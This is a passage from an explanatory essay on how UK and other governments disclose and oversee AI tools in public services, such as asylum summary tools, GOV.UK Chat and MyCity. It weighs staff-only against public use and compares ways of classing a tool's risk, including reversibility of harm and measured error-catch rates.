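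Language models often invent references, but people can also copy them wrongly, so a reference to a nonexistent document doesn't prove that an official used AI. These cases also show that litigation is better at exposing invented references than omissions. A lawyer can search for a cited report and discover that it doesn't exist. But if a summary leaves out an applicant's account of being tortured, the refusal letter may contain only true statements and give the lawyer no reason to suspect the summary. Litigation also exposes mistakes only when people appeal, usually with legal help.

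Public registers are meant to let outsiders find tools without going to court. The UK register covers both staff-facing and public-facing tools. It had just over 70 records in May 2025, according to the UK government's *Working in the open*, and 125 by spring 2026, according to the OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. The government kept its promise to publish, by the end of 2025, a record of every qualifying tool that its departments had identified by March of that year.

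That is progress, but it doesn't mean the register is complete. Departments identified the tools themselves, so the target measures how much of their own list they published. The target also left out tools adopted after March 2025 and those of the public bodies attached to departments. Bodies outside central government, such as the 85 local authorities that use AI transcription in social care, are only encouraged to publish records. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* explains that agencies can withhold details that would help people game a system, and this is most likely to affect fraud flags.

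The asylum tools are the clearest gap. Neither of the tools that asylum caseworkers use has an entry, and the Home Office has no plans to add them. GOV.UK Chat, which makes no decisions, has a long entry covering its model, its test methods and how long it keeps people's questions. That entry is now out of date. It was published in October 2025 and describes a four-week test with up to 2,000 users, but the chatbot is now available to everyone with the app.

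Registers elsewhere have similar problems. Since February 2025, Australian agencies have had to publish statements on their use of AI, but ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many are hard to find or say little of substance. Even a perfect register would show only which tools an agency has, not whether a caseworker used one in a particular case, so it would help a lawyer or journalist more than it would help the cleaner.

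Anyone with an internet connection could test MyCity, but outsiders have to work much harder to examine a staff-only tool that has no register entry. The Open Rights Group spent six months investigating the asylum tools. Two MPs tabled eleven written questions on its behalf and exchanged letters with ministers, and the group collected six responses to freedom of information requests. The Home Office still hasn't released the prompt, the instructions given to the model for summarising. Illingworth wrote a substitute, sat a mock interview and ran the summary a hundred times to see how it changed. That can show how such a tool might behave, but not how the Home Office's own tool does.

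### The arguments for and against keeping tools staff-only

Supporters of staff-only use are right that it removes some serious dangers. Suppose a woman asks a public chatbot whether she will lose her housing support if she leaves a violent partner. A wrong answer could keep her in danger, and nobody would notice that she was frightened or ring her back the next day. An adviser who gets the same wrong answer can ask about her situation, recognise that the answer doesn't fit, and help her in other ways. Because of this danger, the Government Digital Service stops its chatbot from attempting advice at all. Supporters can also point to the UK register. Its records of tools that help civil servants make decisions describe the trained staff involved, according to Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published*.

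Critics reply that the tool's mistakes still reach the public, but in a form people can't recognise. SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system* argues that when officials call the asylum tools "aiding tools", they understate the effect on applicants. On this view, staff-only use mostly protects the agency, because applicants get a decision letter with a human signature and have no reason to ask whether an AI tool was involved.

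The two sides mainly disagree about who is better placed to catch a mistake, and the answer depends on what the mistake is about. A caseworker usually knows the rules better than an applicant does, so letting only trained staff use a tool that explains the rules adds protection, provided that they check its answers. But the applicant knows the facts of her own life better than any official, so if only staff see a summary of those facts, the person most likely to notice an error can't check it.

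The time it takes to correct a mistake matters as much as the number of people who catch it. In the taxi-fare example, a staff tool's mistake about the rule affected 300 applicants a month. Caseworkers caught it in 180 cases, and the other 120 applicants lost money. If all 300 had used a public chatbot instead, and one in ten had opened the linked rule and seen the mistake, the chatbot would have misled the other 270.

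| Months until someone corrects the mistake | People a public chatbot misleads | People who lose money through a staff tool |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 810 | 360 |
| 7 | 1,890 | 840 |
| 24 | 6,480 | 2,880 |

Over the same period, the staff tool harms less than half as many people as the chatbot. But if a charity spots the chatbot's mistake and gets it corrected within three months, while the staff tool's mistake goes unnoticed for seven, the staff tool harms slightly more people (840 against 810). These figures also overstate the chatbot's harm, because some people who get a wrong answer from it will list their taxi fares anyway, and a caseworker will allow them. However, mistakes in public tools aren't always corrected quickly, and MyCity's stayed online long after journalists had reported them. An office can find out which situation it is in by looking up how long it took to discover and correct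 the last few mistakes in each kind of tool.

An office can combine the two approaches by restricting the tool to caseworkers but letting applicants see what it wrote about them. Caseworkers can still catch its mistakes about rules, and applicants can catch its mistakes about facts.

### Other places to draw the line

Neither position holds for every tool, so an assessor may do better with a different dividing line. The law's categories don't settle where to draw it. Palmiotto (2024) argues in *When Is a Decision Automated?* that these categories fit poorly with real systems, which often assist officials instead of replacing them.

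If a benefits office's public chatbot gives the wrong closing time, an applicant wastes an afternoon. But if the internal tool that summarises whether she seems to qualify leaves out her disability, her payments may be too low for years. The summary tool should be classed as riskier, but sorting tools by who uses them does the reverse.

Four other ways of dividing the tools all classify this pair correctly, so choosing between them depends on harder cases. The table adds MyCity and a chatbot that answers caseworkers' questions about the rules.

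| Dividing line | Opening-hours chatbot | Eligibility summary | MyCity | Caseworkers' rules chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the public uses it | Higher risk | Lower risk | Higher risk | Lower risk |
| Closeness to an official decision | Lower risk | Higher risk | Lower risk | Higher risk |
| Whether the output concerns a named person | Lower risk | Higher risk | Lower risk | Lower risk |
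| How hard the output is to check | Lower risk | Higher risk | Lower risk | Lower risk |
| How hard the harm is to reverse | Lower risk | Higher risk | Higher risk | Higher risk |

Judging a tool's risk by how close it is to an official decision misses the risk of MyCity, because the decision was made by a landlord, who acted directly on the tool's answer, and no official was involved in it. Counting everyone's decisions would include MyCity, but it would also include nearly every other tool, even one that only helps people decide when to catch a bus, so the test would no longer distinguish much between tools.

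The easiest test to apply is whether the output concerns a named person. An assessor only needs to look at a few outputs, and a supplier can't change the result by rewriting a brochure. But the test misses the wrong answer about taxi fares, because that answer was a general statement of the rules. It also flags harmless tools, such as software that reminds people by name about their appointments.

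People often don't check answers, even when checking is easy. Anyone could have looked up the law on tips or on medical costs, and lawyers have filed citations to cases that don't exist. An assessor should therefore ask how often people catch mistakes, not just how easy the answers are to check. A seeded-error test can measure this for staff. For a public tool, the office can give volunteers questions and answers, some of them deliberately wrong, and see how many follow the link.

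Reversibility is the only one of the four that sorts all these tools correctly, but it has weaknesses. It ignores how often a tool is wrong, and the same mistake can be trivial for one person and permanent for another. A wrong closing time matters far more on the last day for filing an appeal. Whether harm is reversible also depends on whether the person finds out. If the cleaner learns of the missing deduction, she can ask for the money back, but SNAP rules generally limit repayment to 12 months of lost benefits. If she finds out after three years, she permanently loses about two years' worth. The same error would be almost fully reversible in an office that sent her the notes at the start.

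Reversibility is therefore most useful for deciding how much evidence to require. For the opening-hours chatbot, a monthly check of its answers against the office's timetable would be enough. The office should ask for much more evidence for the eligibility summary, including a measured catch rate, a record of how quickly the office has corrected past mistakes, and proof that applicants can see what the tool wrote about them.
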